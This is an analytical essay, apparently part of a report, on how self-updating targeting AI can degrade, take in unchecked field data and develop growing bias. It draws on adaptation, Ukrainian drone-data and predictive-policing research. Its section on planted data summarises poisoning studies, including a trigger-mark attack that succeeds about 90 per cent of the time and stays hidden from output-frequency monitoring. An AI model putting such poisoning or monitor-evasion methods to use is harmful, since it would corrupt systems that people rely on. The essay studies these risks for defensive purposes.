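Updates can make a model worse even when every label is correct. Suppose developers take a model trained on desert footage and train it for a month on snowy forest. The model uses the same parameters for both landscapes, so an update that improves its performance in the forest may weaken its ability to tell a truck from a sand-coloured rock. The loss will not reflect this, because it now measures only performance in the forest. If the model is then used in the desert again, it may do worse than it did before the forest training. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

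Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old pictures into the new training set, or by adding a loss penalty for large changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Mixing in old pictures is easier when developers retrain and redeploy a model, because they still have their archive, than when a model learns on a drone that doesn't carry the old data. Both methods also slow new learning. Project Maven's one-day loop in 2018 used labels from people, which avoided the problem of pseudo-labels but not the problem of forgetting.

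An update can raise a model's average accuracy while introducing serious new errors. Suppose an old model classifies 900 of 1,000 vehicles correctly. An update fixes 60 of its 100 mistakes but misclassifies 20 vehicles that the old model got right. Accuracy rises from 90 to 94 per cent, so the update looks like a plain improvement to anyone who sees only that figure. If those 20 vehicles are all ambulances, the new model would be unacceptable. Researchers call these new errors negative flips, and finding them requires comparing the two versions case by case.

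Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) also broke down an average in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, but by condition rather than by picture. They applied 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels each to a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, which gave 75 conditions of 10,000 pictures each. Tent raised average accuracy by about 13 percentage points over the frozen model. On the worst condition, accuracy rose from 27 to 67 per cent.

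Yet Tent did worse than the frozen model in six of the 75 conditions, and two related methods did worse in seven. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the frozen model was already right at least about 90 per cent of the time. The losses were small, such as 1.1 points for Tent at the lowest level of brightness change. For targeting, where the losses occurred matters more than their size, because a model that has just passed its tests will often be working in conditions it already handles well, where an update has little to improve.

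Adding data for some categories can also make a system worse at recognizing another. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) tests a radar recognition network when one vehicle type has no training images from the test angle but the others do. The network recognizes that type less well than when none of the types have such images, and it assigns most pictures of it to the types it has seen from that angle. An army that adds new images of enemy vehicles, but none of civilian vehicles from the same angle, might therefore make its system more likely to mistake civilian vehicles for enemy ones.

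Kapusta and colleagues call for continued monitoring, periodic re-testing and careful control of versions to prevent such regressions.

### What happens over millions of images

Early tests of adaptation were short. Press and colleagues built a much longer one from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 everyday categories. They damaged each picture with two effects, slowly fading one out while strengthening the other. Each run contained 7.5 million pictures, ten times as many as the usual long test. The 27 runs covered three levels of difficulty, three speeds of change and three orders of effects. The adapting models received no labels. The researchers counted a model as collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the frozen model.

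The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent for some of the methods. Guessing at random would score 0.1.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen model | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Rescaling to each batch, with no gradient steps | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA, which restores 0.1% of its parameters at every step | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA, which ignores uncertain or repetitive predictions | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
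| EATA, which adds to ETA a penalty for moving far from the original parameters | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb, which returns to the original parameters every 1,000 steps | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Of the seven methods that carried gradient updates forward without full resets, six collapsed on at least one level. The exception, EATA, performed worse than the frozen model when the researchers switched to a different type of network, a vision transformer. Simple rescaling did not collapse, probably because it starts afresh with every batch, so nothing accumulates.

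RDumb is almost the same as ETA apart from its resets, which raised accuracy on the medium level from 1.1 to 38.9 per cent. Resetting works because ETA adapts quickly. Its accuracy on a new kind of damage peaked after about 200 steps and then slowly declined, so a reset undoes the decline with only a brief loss of accuracy. The exact interval between resets mattered little in a separate trial, where accuracy stayed between 46.0 and 46.7 per cent for intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps.

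A test that is too short can thus approve a method that later fails. On the older test of 750,000 pictures, ETA scored 43.8 per cent, against 18.0 for the frozen model, and showed no sign of collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse either, and Tent improved slightly when the same kind of damage returned. But their stream was 256 batches long, whereas each run in *RDumb* had more than 100,000. Their result, though good evidence about a short mission, is therefore weak evidence about a system that adapts for months.

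More recent methods are better protected, but many still fail. A common protection uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student takes the gradient steps. The teacher supplies the pseudo-labels and is a running average of the student, moving a thousandth of the way towards it at each step. After 5,000 steps, the original model's parameters directly contribute less than 1 per cent of the weight in that average.

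Sójka and colleagues tested four such methods on five image sets, repeating four of the sets 20 times and using the long *RDumb* stream as the fifth. They ran each combination with two batch sizes, and in 21 of the 40 tests the method ended at least one point below the frozen model. When they kept the teacher fixed and let only the student learn, collapse occurred three times. The share of negative flips generally rose over time with adapting teachers and stayed level with fixed ones.

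A fixed teacher limits how far the student can adapt. On one repeated ImageNet test, fixing the teacher cut CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8 to 35.4 per cent. A teacher that updated more slowly looked like a good compromise over 20 repetitions, but by 100 it had fallen well below the fixed one.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, ran methods published up to 2025 on the same long streams. PALM, from 2025, scored 1.6 per cent on the easy level, where the frozen model scored 33.9 per cent. EATA, the method that had held up in 2023, fell below the frozen model on the hard level in their rerun, so even a stable method may depend on details of the set-up. They also tracked ETA's predictions for ten chosen categories. It predicted all ten at first, then abruptly stopped predicting any of them, although pictures from those categories kept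 coming.

The researchers' own method resets only when predictions become unusually concentrated on a few categories, and it often resets only the layers nearest the output. On the hard level it reached 22.2 per cent accuracy, against 15.4 per cent for the same base method with resets at fixed intervals. Its accuracy also rose from 35.7 to 43.0 per cent over 20 visits to the same kinds of damage, while accuracy with fixed resets barely changed. A full reset removes useful learning along with the errors.

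Accuracy often collapses under repeated updates, but not always. *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026) reports stable accuracy over ten repeated cycles with a method that freezes the original model and adapts only a small set of statistics. Methods that stay stable tend to keep some fixed tie to the original model, which also limits how much they can learn.

### From photographs to infrared, radar and sonar

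None of these experiments involved a weapon, and no weapon is publicly known to adapt in this way. The mechanism still carries over, because an update takes the same form whether its numbers come from a camera or a radar, and wrong pseudo-labels can make the update wrong in either case. The problem also extends beyond images. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes weather-forecasting models that diverged as they adapted, and treats this as the same failure.

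These percentages do not apply directly to targeting systems, which tend to use far fewer than 1,000 categories. The damage to the photographs was also artificial, and no army would knowingly field a model that is right 17 per cent of the time. Lim and colleagues suggest that having fewer categories may bring earlier collapse, since several methods lost accuracy over 20 visits to a dataset with 109. But in tests by Sójka and colleagues, some methods remained far more accurate than the frozen model on a dataset with only ten, so the number of categories cannot fully explain the collapse.

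The number of objects that arrive at a time may matter more. On the repeated ImageNet test mentioned above, CoTTA scored 52.8 per cent with 64 pictures in a batch but only 3.8 per cent with ten. A drone that sees a handful of vehicles in an hour would have to adapt from very small batches or wait a long time between updates.

The order in which pictures arrive also matters. Hoang and colleagues ran a method called RoTTA on the same ten-category set 20 times, with pictures of the same category tending to arrive together. It did well for the first few cycles and then became worse than the frozen model. Sójka and colleagues also repeated that set 20 times, but with the categories well mixed, and RoTTA stayed more than 20 points above the frozen model. The order of the pictures is a likely reason for the difference. Military vehicles often travel in convoys and civilian ones in traffic jams,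 which is closer to the grouped order in Hoang and colleagues' test.

MSTAR, a public set of radar images that researchers have long used to test vehicle recognition, is far too small to provide a varied stream of millions of images. Its standard split has 3,671 training and 3,203 test images of ten vehicle types, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026).

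The standard test is also easy. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) reports that the radar looks down at an angle of 17 degrees in training and 15 in the test, while harder versions go up to 45 degrees. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reports that changes of angle, resolution or sensor can make different vehicle types look more alike. In the truck example, such changes would bring the two averages closer together and put more vehicles near the threshold, where pseudo-labels are least reliable.

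Networks score about 99 per cent on the standard vehicle-recognition test, but *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* points out that part of that score comes from the ground around the vehicle. A system that keeps learning could come to rely on the ground even more. If enemy vehicles have stood on wet grass for a month, the labels the system assigns them (pseudo-labels) may teach it to associate the radar echo of wet grass with the category "military", and it could then label a tractor parked there as military too.

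For infrared and sonar, the argument is based on how the sensors work. A truck's infrared image changes with the sun, the weather and the heat of its engine, so a system that adapted to each change would go through similar conditions every day, much like the repeated cycles in these experiments. A sonar may scan flat sand for hours without encountering a mine, and nearly all the data it adapts to in that time belongs to one category. Developers could test both cases by replaying recorded missions through an adapting model and comparing its outputs with ground truth withheld from the model.

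## What data the system takes in and why it is hard to control

In the experiments on repeated updates, researchers chose every picture and knew what it showed, though they did not give the model this information. They could also rerun the same stream of pictures. A system that learns from operations takes in whatever its sensors and other sources deliver, and people may never look at most of it.

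Learning from data that nobody selected, checked or can trace is uncontrolled data acquisition. Three questions help to identify it:

1. Did anyone choose these data for the system to learn from?
2. Has anyone checked them against the ground truth?
3. Can anyone trace an item to its source and to the versions of the model that learned from it, and remove it later?

The same data can pass one of these tests and fail another. In Project Maven's one-day loop, people chose and relabelled the frames, but that alone doesn't let anyone trace a frame through later versions. When a drone adapts to every picture in flight, its commander has chosen the road it flies along but not the trucks on it. Such a drone fails all three tests unless it at least records what it saw.

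### Four sources of data

The answers in this table are what one would expect in general, not a description of any particular army.

| Source | Did anyone choose the data? | Has anyone checked them? | Can anyone trace them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeds from an army's own sensors | Somebody chose the route, but not what passed the camera | Rarely, because there is too much | Yes, if the recording survives the flight |
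| Intercepted communications | Somebody chose the frequencies, but not the speakers | Linguists may check the translation, but seldom whether the speaker told the truth | To an antenna and a time, often not to a person |
| Data from other units or allies | Others chose them, for their own purposes | Perhaps, by the other army's rules | Only if the records come with the data |
| Captured phones, documents and equipment | Soldiers took what they found, or what the enemy left for them | Specialists may examine them, which takes time | To the place of capture, if somebody wrote it down |

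Data pooled by allies can be labelled inconsistently even when both armies are careful. One army might label every green truck "military truck", while its ally uses that label only for trucks that a second source has confirmed. Two identical trucks can then carry different labels in the merged archive, and a developer who sees only the archive cannot tell why.

*The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kostopoulos, 2019) divides the path of data into creation, collection, organization and use. When developers retrain a model, people can catch errors while they clean and label the data. When a system learns on board, data can go from creation to use in seconds, which leaves no time for people to check it.

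### How field data can be wrong

**Coverage.** A system learns only from the places it has visited. If drones mostly watch roads near the front, where few civilians remain, the model sees many military trucks and hardly any bakery vans. (Uneven surveillance can also make bias grow over time, a problem that the next section takes up.)

**Sensors.** Dust on a lens, low sun and murky water can all degrade an image. *War Machine Learning*, a dissertation by the former Finnish naval officer Vasankari (2026), includes a study of sonar images in which poor sensor data made the model fail. Some civilian evidence comes from self-driving cars, which are hit from behind in half of their crashes, compared with around 30 per cent for human drivers (Cummings, 2026). One likely reason is that the cars brake hard for obstacles that do not exist. The cause of these false detections is unknown, although shadows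 and low sun are suspected. A model that uses such a detection as a pseudo-label, meaning a label it generates itself and then trains on, may make the same error more often.

Most field data arrive without labels, and the labels people add later can be wrong. More than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) consistently complained of uneven data quality. One developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", considers good labels far more important than a good model. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, puts more weight on the quantity of data and trains his system on millions of videos.

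Whether collecting more data makes up for labelling errors depends on the kind of error. A larger collection helps if annotators mislabel 5 per cent of trucks at random, because the mistakes partly cancel out. It does not help if they label every ambulance "military truck", because the added data contains the same mistake.

Training pictures and their labels can both go out of date. Russian crews add cages and improvised armour to their tanks, and a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise them, as CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* explains. After an army returns a requisitioned civilian truck, the archive may still contain 200 pictures of it labelled "military".

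An enemy can deceive the system with a decoy such as a wooden tank, and the system may learn from it as if it were real. Simpler tricks have worked on civilian software. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes how researchers used tape to make a 35 mph sign look more like 85, and a Tesla accelerated in response. If a decoy fools a model that no longer learns, the model can recover as soon as the decoy is out of view, but a model that has learned from the decoy may repeat the error elsewhere.

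### Failures that people can expect in kind but not in detail

The fullest treatment of these problems is *Known Unknowns*, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). In it, Holland Michel (2021) argues that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used to build and test it. War makes all four conditions hard to meet. Some failures are therefore certain, but nobody can predict exactly what they will be.

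Popular Science reports that in October 2020 an executive at a military sensor company demonstrated a targeting algorithm that supposedly distinguished military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the software marked a person in a car park and a tree as identical targets. Once testers have seen this error, they can warn soldiers about trees. But if an infrared sensor mistook the heat of several radiators standing close together for a group of people, and this had never come up in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until after they had fired.

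An error can also affect the decisions of soldiers who rely on the system. Holland Michel described to Popular Science a hypothetical reconnaissance drone that, because of bad data, rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers who rely on that rating cannot know it is faulty, and in a fast operation they may have no time to check.

In UNIDIR's press release on the study (2021), Holland Michel calls autonomous systems unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The claim seems a little strong, since tired human lookouts also fail in unforeseen ways. A clearer difference is that a thousand drones running the same model can all mistake radiators for people on the same night.

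The argument applies to frozen models as well as learning ones. Learning could help, because an update can correct the radiator error once somebody discovers it. But a system that learns only from its own pseudo-labels cannot detect the error.

### Ukraine's archive of combat footage

Ukraine shows how much data a modern war produces. The Russia analyst Samuel Bendett told International Policy Digest that Ukraine's systems had gathered about two million hours of frontline drone video by December 2024. Someone watching 2,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to see it all. Euromaidan Press reported in March 2026 that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones were in the air, recording many terabytes a day.

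In the same month, Ukraine opened some of this material to its allies for training drone software, as Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* described millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. These frames already help retrain the networks that detect targets in DELTA, the army's battle-management system.

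The published figures are not fully consistent. Antena 3 (2026) quotes a post by Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, that mentions thousands of missions rather than tens of thousands. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, cites a ministry figure of more than 100,000 drone video feeds analysed each month, while UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* cites a figure of more than 50,000 streams from the same ministry. The ministry may have counted different things or different months. It also says the software helps identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets, but that figure does not show how many civilian objects the software flags.

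Britain signed an agreement in August 2026 to become the first foreign partner with access to the platform that holds the training data, Avengers AI Labs. Several of the access rules are public:

- Up to 12 British companies can train models inside the platform, but the data do not leave it, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*.
- Ukraine anonymises the frames, of which there are more than five million, and releases them only after a delay, as Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports.
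- Access is free, but companies must give the Ukrainian army licences for the software they develop. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays a New York Times report, adds that about 30 Ukrainian companies already use the platform.
- Each company gets data suited to its product, while the government keeps control of the whole database, according to CEPA.

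The text of the Fakti.bg article, unlike its headline, refers to five million frames. At 30 frames a second, these would fill about 46 hours of video, a tiny part of two million hours, so a person or program must have selected them. The annotated collection is therefore much better selected than a raw feed, but the people or software making the selection also determine which situations a model is never trained on.

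The ministry says the frames are annotated but does not say who annotates them. If people label a truck from the drone video alone, they rely on the same blurred picture as the model, so their label is an informed opinion, not ground truth. Someone would need another source, such as a patrol that reached the truck, to establish what it was.

Companies train inside the platform, so Ukraine can in principle log which frames went into which model. But companies do not view the combat videos directly, according to *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео* on the Ukrainian news site Головне в Україні. This rule keeps secrets safe, but it also makes wrong labels harder for a developer to notice. Fakti.bg cites the head of one company as saying that its model produced false signals less than 5 per cent of the time during training. If the labels used to count those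 false signals were wrong, the true rate could be higher.

Some footage may leave this platform. Two months before the British agreement, Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the American company Enabled Intelligence was to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the conflict. This suggests a separate arrangement, and each additional copy of an archive makes it harder to trace and remove an item.

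### Civilians in the data

A camera used to find military trucks also records the people who live along the road, and decision support systems can take in much more data about them. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a briefing from a campaign group, warns that autonomous weapons may combine civilian, biometric, social-media, commercial and military data. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes Palantir's Gotham, a platform for armies and intelligence agencies, as drawing on satellites, sensors, radar, bank transactions and social media to find links between people, objects and events. This is evidence of wide data collection, but it doesn't show that any targeting model learns from bank records.

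Personal data are especially hard to check. An analyst can look at a picture again to see whether it shows a tank, but a phone detected at a suspect's house every week may belong to a fighter, a nurse or a cousin. The person concerned usually does not know the data exist and cannot correct them.

Data protection law offers limited help, partly because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets states restrict people's rights for defence and national security. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, stresses that each restriction must still be necessary and proportionate. Even when someone has a right to deletion, erasing a file from a server does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

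### Research on planted data

An enemy who knows that a system learns from its surroundings may try to manipulate the data it learns from. Researchers call this data poisoning and have studied it on civilian image models.

In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) tested a model that adapts to pictures from several users at once, one of them hostile. The hostile user wanted the model to misclassify only pictures that carried a particular mark. The attack succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on three standard sets of damaged photographs, and existing defences did little to stop it. Earlier attacks usually pushed many pictures into one category, which is easy to notice. In this attack, the model's other predictions stayed close to normal, so someone monitoring how often each category came up would have noticed little wrong.

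The effects of poisoned data can also spread when systems share what they learn. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studied devices that adapt locally and send their changes to a server, which averages them into a common model. One or a few compromised devices substantially reduced accuracy on the uncompromised ones. The researchers note that earlier attacks on single models also needed only a small fraction of malicious images. Common defences, such as limiting the size of any one contribution, reduce the danger but don't remove it, and they often make the model less accurate.

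These experiments gave the attackers advantages that an enemy might lack. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker had a copy of the original model and could feed it digital pictures directly. Someone trying to mislead a drone would have to place real objects in front of its camera, at unknown distances and in unknown light, and 90 per cent is probably far too high an estimate for that. An enemy could get a copy of the model from a crashed drone, though. The results best support a warning against treating average accuracy or normal-looking outputs as proof that nobody has tampered with a model.

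### Taking data out again

If an army discovers that some of its training data were planted, or that it had no right to use them, it can easily delete the files. But each update started from the parameters the previous one produced, so the deleted data still affect every version trained since they were first used.

In the earlier example of a system that stores average scores, seven civilian trucks scoring 6 reduce the threshold from 5 to 3.96. Ten civilian vehicles scoring 4 then arrive. Because they now exceed the threshold, the system counts them as military too, and the threshold falls to about 2.7.

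An investigator later learns that the seven trucks were civilian and recalculates the military average without them. The threshold rises only to about 3.0, because the ten later vehicles still count as military. Without the seven trucks, the system would have classed those ten as civilian, and they would have raised the civilian average instead. If the investigator replays everything in order from the start, the threshold comes out at about 6.3. Most of the error that remained after removing the bad data came from labels that the bad data had caused.

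To remove the influence of bad data by repeating the training without it, developers need the original model, all the later data and a record of their order. Developers who retrain models at a base may have all of these, although retraining a large network takes time and computing power. A drone that adapts in flight and discards its pictures can't be retrained this way. Its operators can reload a version saved before the bad data arrived, but they lose everything useful it has learned since. Researchers are developing approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, to remove the influence of chosen data without repeating the training, but it is difficult to prove that these methods have removed all of it from a neural network.

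### Deciding what to let in

Since removal is so difficult, it is usually better to stop bad data before the model learns from them. An army can combine several controls, but each has drawbacks.

Source records show which sensor recorded each item, when and where, who labelled it and which versions of the model used it. They make tracing possible, but they are also valuable and must be kept secret. Walrus warned that training footage can reveal where units operate, their tactics and their targets, and a full set of records would reveal even more. Anonymising the data protects the units but may remove details a developer needs to investigate an error. A jammed drone can still write the records, but nobody can compare them with other sources until it returns.

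Under a quarantine, the army holds new data for a while before any model may learn from them, so that a patrol, a second sensor or a report of a mistaken strike has time to contradict them. Ukraine's delay in releasing frames could have this effect, although its main purpose may well be secrecy. A quarantine also keeps the model out of date for longer. CEPA describes innovation cycles at the front that last months or sometimes weeks, so a two-week quarantine could take up much of the time in which new data are useful. It would also have ruled out Maven's one-day loop.

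**Human sampling.** People check a random selection instead of the whole stream. If a share $p$ of the items is bad, the chance that a sample of $n$ items contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If 1 per cent of the items are bad, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Checking that sample takes 50 minutes at ten seconds a picture. If only 0.1 per cent are bad, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 pictures and more than eight hours. Sampling is therefore good at catching problems that affect many pictures, such as a dirty lens or a careless annotator, but it is likely to miss a few planted pictures, which the checker might not recognise even if they were in the sample. Commanders will be tempted to shrink the sample when time is short.

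The usual method of combining updates, which Iftee and colleagues also use, gives a device more weight in the average the more items it has processed. If nine drones see 10 vehicles each and a tenth sees 910, the tenth determines 91 per cent of the result. Capping the count at 50 vehicles per drone reduces the tenth drone's share to 36 per cent, but the army then loses most of what it could learn from a drone on a busy road. Jamming makes this loss worse, because the few drones whose updates still get through may be the only source of fresh data.

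Quarantining new data and having people check samples of it both take time, and sampling usually also needs a working communications link. Either time or the link is missing in the situations where on-board learning is most attractive, so an army that insists on these controls has to keep the model frozen and store the new data until it can be checked.

As a compromise, a military could let a drone adapt in flight and discard the changes when it lands, so that no unchecked changes carry over to the next mission. But the drone could still attack a target during the flight because of data that nobody had seen.

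## How a system's own outputs can make its bias grow

Even if an army checks every picture before a model learns from it, the system's own detections influence which pictures are taken. If the software finds two military trucks in a valley, commanders will probably send the drones back there. The archive then fills with pictures of that valley, and the next version learns mostly from them, even if every label is correct.

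Bias is systematic error that affects some groups, places or kinds of object more than others. Bias creep is the growth of such bias through successive updates, each of which may look harmless.

### Telling bias creep from similar problems

The figures in this table are invented. They show the share of civilian trucks that a system wrongly flags in two districts.

| | River district | Hill district | Gap |
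| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At launch | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| After model drift that affects both alike | 9% | 12% | 3 points |
| After bias creep | 5% | 14% | 9 points |

The system is already biased against drivers in the hills at launch, before any update. Model drift that affects both districts equally endangers more drivers but leaves the error gap between the districts at three points, while bias creep widens it to nine. If both districts have the same traffic, the average error is 10.5 per cent after the drift and 9.5 per cent after the bias creep, so someone who looks only at averages will mistake the bias creep for the milder problem.

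A frozen model can also cause more unequal harm over time. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent in a conflict. Because of this data drift, a model that fails to recognise people in wheelchairs will miss more civilians as that share rises, even though the model itself has not changed.

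Automation bias lies in the users, who can over-trust even a system that treats every group alike. But it makes a biased output more likely to lead to an attack, which is why SIPRI calls such habits of mind a "risk magnifier". It can also add to bias creep if developers use analysts' approvals as training labels.

### Where the bias starts

SIPRI groups the sources of bias in military AI under three headings.

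- **Society.** Training data reflect existing inequalities. They may contain few pictures of an ethnic minority, or too many news photographs that show terrorists as dark-skinned.
- **Data processing and algorithm development.** Developers choose labels and proxies, which are indirect signs of something they cannot measure. Prepaid phone cards might serve as a sign of membership in an armed group, although in some places many civilians use them.
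- **Use.** The system meets conditions its developers did not foresee, or adapts to the preferences of the people who operate it.

SIPRI defines bias as an unintended and unfair inclination towards or against people, which is narrower than the definition in the table above. Its report draws on published research, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. The report is good evidence of what specialists expect to go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often any fielded system has gone wrong.

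Bias from society and from development is mostly present at launch, while bias from use appears later. A learning system can link them. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun 2024), an earlier SIPRI paper, describes a dataset that correctly records where forces have targeted terrorist cells. The record is still skewed if those forces watched some places much more closely than others, and a model trained on it may send the next drones to the places that were watched most closely.

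### The loop

Bias creep can arise from a loop with four steps:

1. The system's outputs influence where sensors look and whom forces search or strike.
2. Those actions determine which people and objects anyone examines closely.
3. The examined cases receive labels, and the others usually do not.
4. The labelled cases train the next version, whose outputs start the loop again.

A frozen model breaks the loop at the fourth step, unless the system adds its detections to a store of reference examples. A team that releases a new version every 90 days goes through the loop about four times a year, while a system that learns on board could go through it many times in one flight.

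### Two districts

Suppose an army has recorded 60 detections in the river district and 40 in the hills. It divides 100 hours of drone surveillance between them in that ratio, adds the new detections to the old ones, and divides the next 100 hours in the updated ratio. To isolate the effect of this feedback loop, assume every detection is correct.

If both districts yield one target per ten hours of surveillance, 60 hours by the river produce 6 detections and 40 hours in the hills produce 4. The totals are now 66 and 44, which is still 60:40. The river district gets 50% more surveillance than the hills even though it has no more targets, and on average this never corrects itself. The army could correct it using its own records, which show the same detection rate in both districts (6 in 60 hours and 4 in 40), but it counts only detections and ignores the hours.

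Now let the river district yield 0.12 detections an hour and the hills 0.10. The first round produces 7.2 and 4 detections on average, so the river district's share becomes

$$\frac{60 + 7.2}{(60 + 7.2) + (40 + 4)} = 60.4\%.$$

If hours should be allocated in proportion to detection rates, the river district's correct share is 0.12 out of 0.22, or 54.5 per cent. Its share started above that and rises further with every round.

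| Rounds completed | River's share if all past detections count | River's share if only the latest round counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 64.3% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 90.3% |
| 100 | about 70% | almost 100% |

Retaining old data slows the feedback loop a great deal. Developers often prefer recent data because old data go out of date, but here that preference makes the skew grow much faster.

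Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a similar rule for police patrols. Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to suggest where officers should go. Their model is an urn containing one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day, an officer goes to the area matching a ball drawn at random, and a crime discovered there adds another ball of the same colour. If officers find crime on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent of visits to the other, they eventually go only to the second.

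When the rates are equal, the long-run share is random and follows a beta distribution set by the starting counts. With 60 and 40 balls at the start, the share settles between about 50 and 70 per cent in 95 of 100 runs. With 6 and 4, the range is about 30 to 86 per cent. A few chance detections early in a campaign could therefore fix the pattern of surveillance for years.

The researchers also looked at crimes that residents report, which enter the records whether or not an officer was present. If such reports carry half the weight in the two-district example, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the river district 56.8 per cent in the long run, which is still too much but far below 100. The nearest military equivalent might be troops reporting where enemy shells came from. Such reports help only to the extent that they reflect true rates everywhere, and troops report mostly from where they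 are stationed.

### What police data showed

To test the model on a real city, Ensign and colleagues started an urn with police counts of past incidents in two Oakland districts (609 and 379) and used survey-based estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. By those estimates, the busier district should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. When the urn learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it ended up sending nearly all patrols to that district. The team then simulated a year of PredPol, a commercial program, 300 times. Its allocations varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right share.

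The Oakland data came from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which compared drug arrests with estimated drug use. Police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere, while estimated use was fairly even across the city. PredPol's published algorithm, run on these records, would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the software sent them, the algorithm assigned a steadily higher probability of crime to the places it had already picked.

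That study simulated the loop using real records. The Markup (2021) points out that it included no predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Others objected that PredPol works from crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data included reports without an arrest, and that uneven reporting by residents can also skew data. A later simulation, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), produced the same pattern for Baltimore, with patrols less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day.

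A field experiment reported in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, found no such bias. It used data from three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 small target areas, chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst, with the choice between the two made at random. The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. About twice as many arrests were made in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but more crime happened there, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

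Two of the three authors co-founded PredPol, which is a reason for some caution, although random assignment makes the comparison fairly strong. The larger limitation is that the study compared the software with analysts, so a bias common to both would not show up, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge for arrests generally. The maps also alternated within the same divisions, so if patrols had changed the crime records, both kinds of map would have drawn on the changed records, and the difference between them would have revealed little about the effect.

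The Los Angeles and Oakland findings can both be right because they involve different kinds of crime. The Los Angeles algorithm learned from burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report themselves. The Oakland findings concern drug crime, which enters the records mostly when police go looking for it. A targeting system that learns from its own sensors' detections is closer to the Oakland case, because its data also depend on where its sensors are pointed.

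War differs from policing in ways that could weaken or strengthen the feedback loop. Fighters who notice drones over the river may move to the hills, which would lower the detection rate by the river and draw surveillance away again. Civilians can't move so easily, so if many of the detections are farmers' trucks, the detections will continue and the drones will keep returning to the river.

### People whom nobody checks

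Unequal surveillance skews the data in the two districts, but selective labels can skew data even within a single district. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, defines the term as not observing outcomes under one of the possible decisions. An employer learns how well an applicant performs only after hiring that person. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that defendant would have returned for trial.

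Militaries usually check only the people a targeting system has flagged. Suppose 1,000 men in a valley carry rifles, nearly all for hunting, and 20 of them are fighters. The system flags 50 of the men because they also travel in groups, and patrols find that 18 of these are fighters. Fighters therefore make up 36 per cent of the checked men but only 2 per cent of all the men with rifles. The other 950 men are never labelled, so if developers train the next version only on checked cases, it will give far too much weight to rifles and may start to flag hunters who walk alone.

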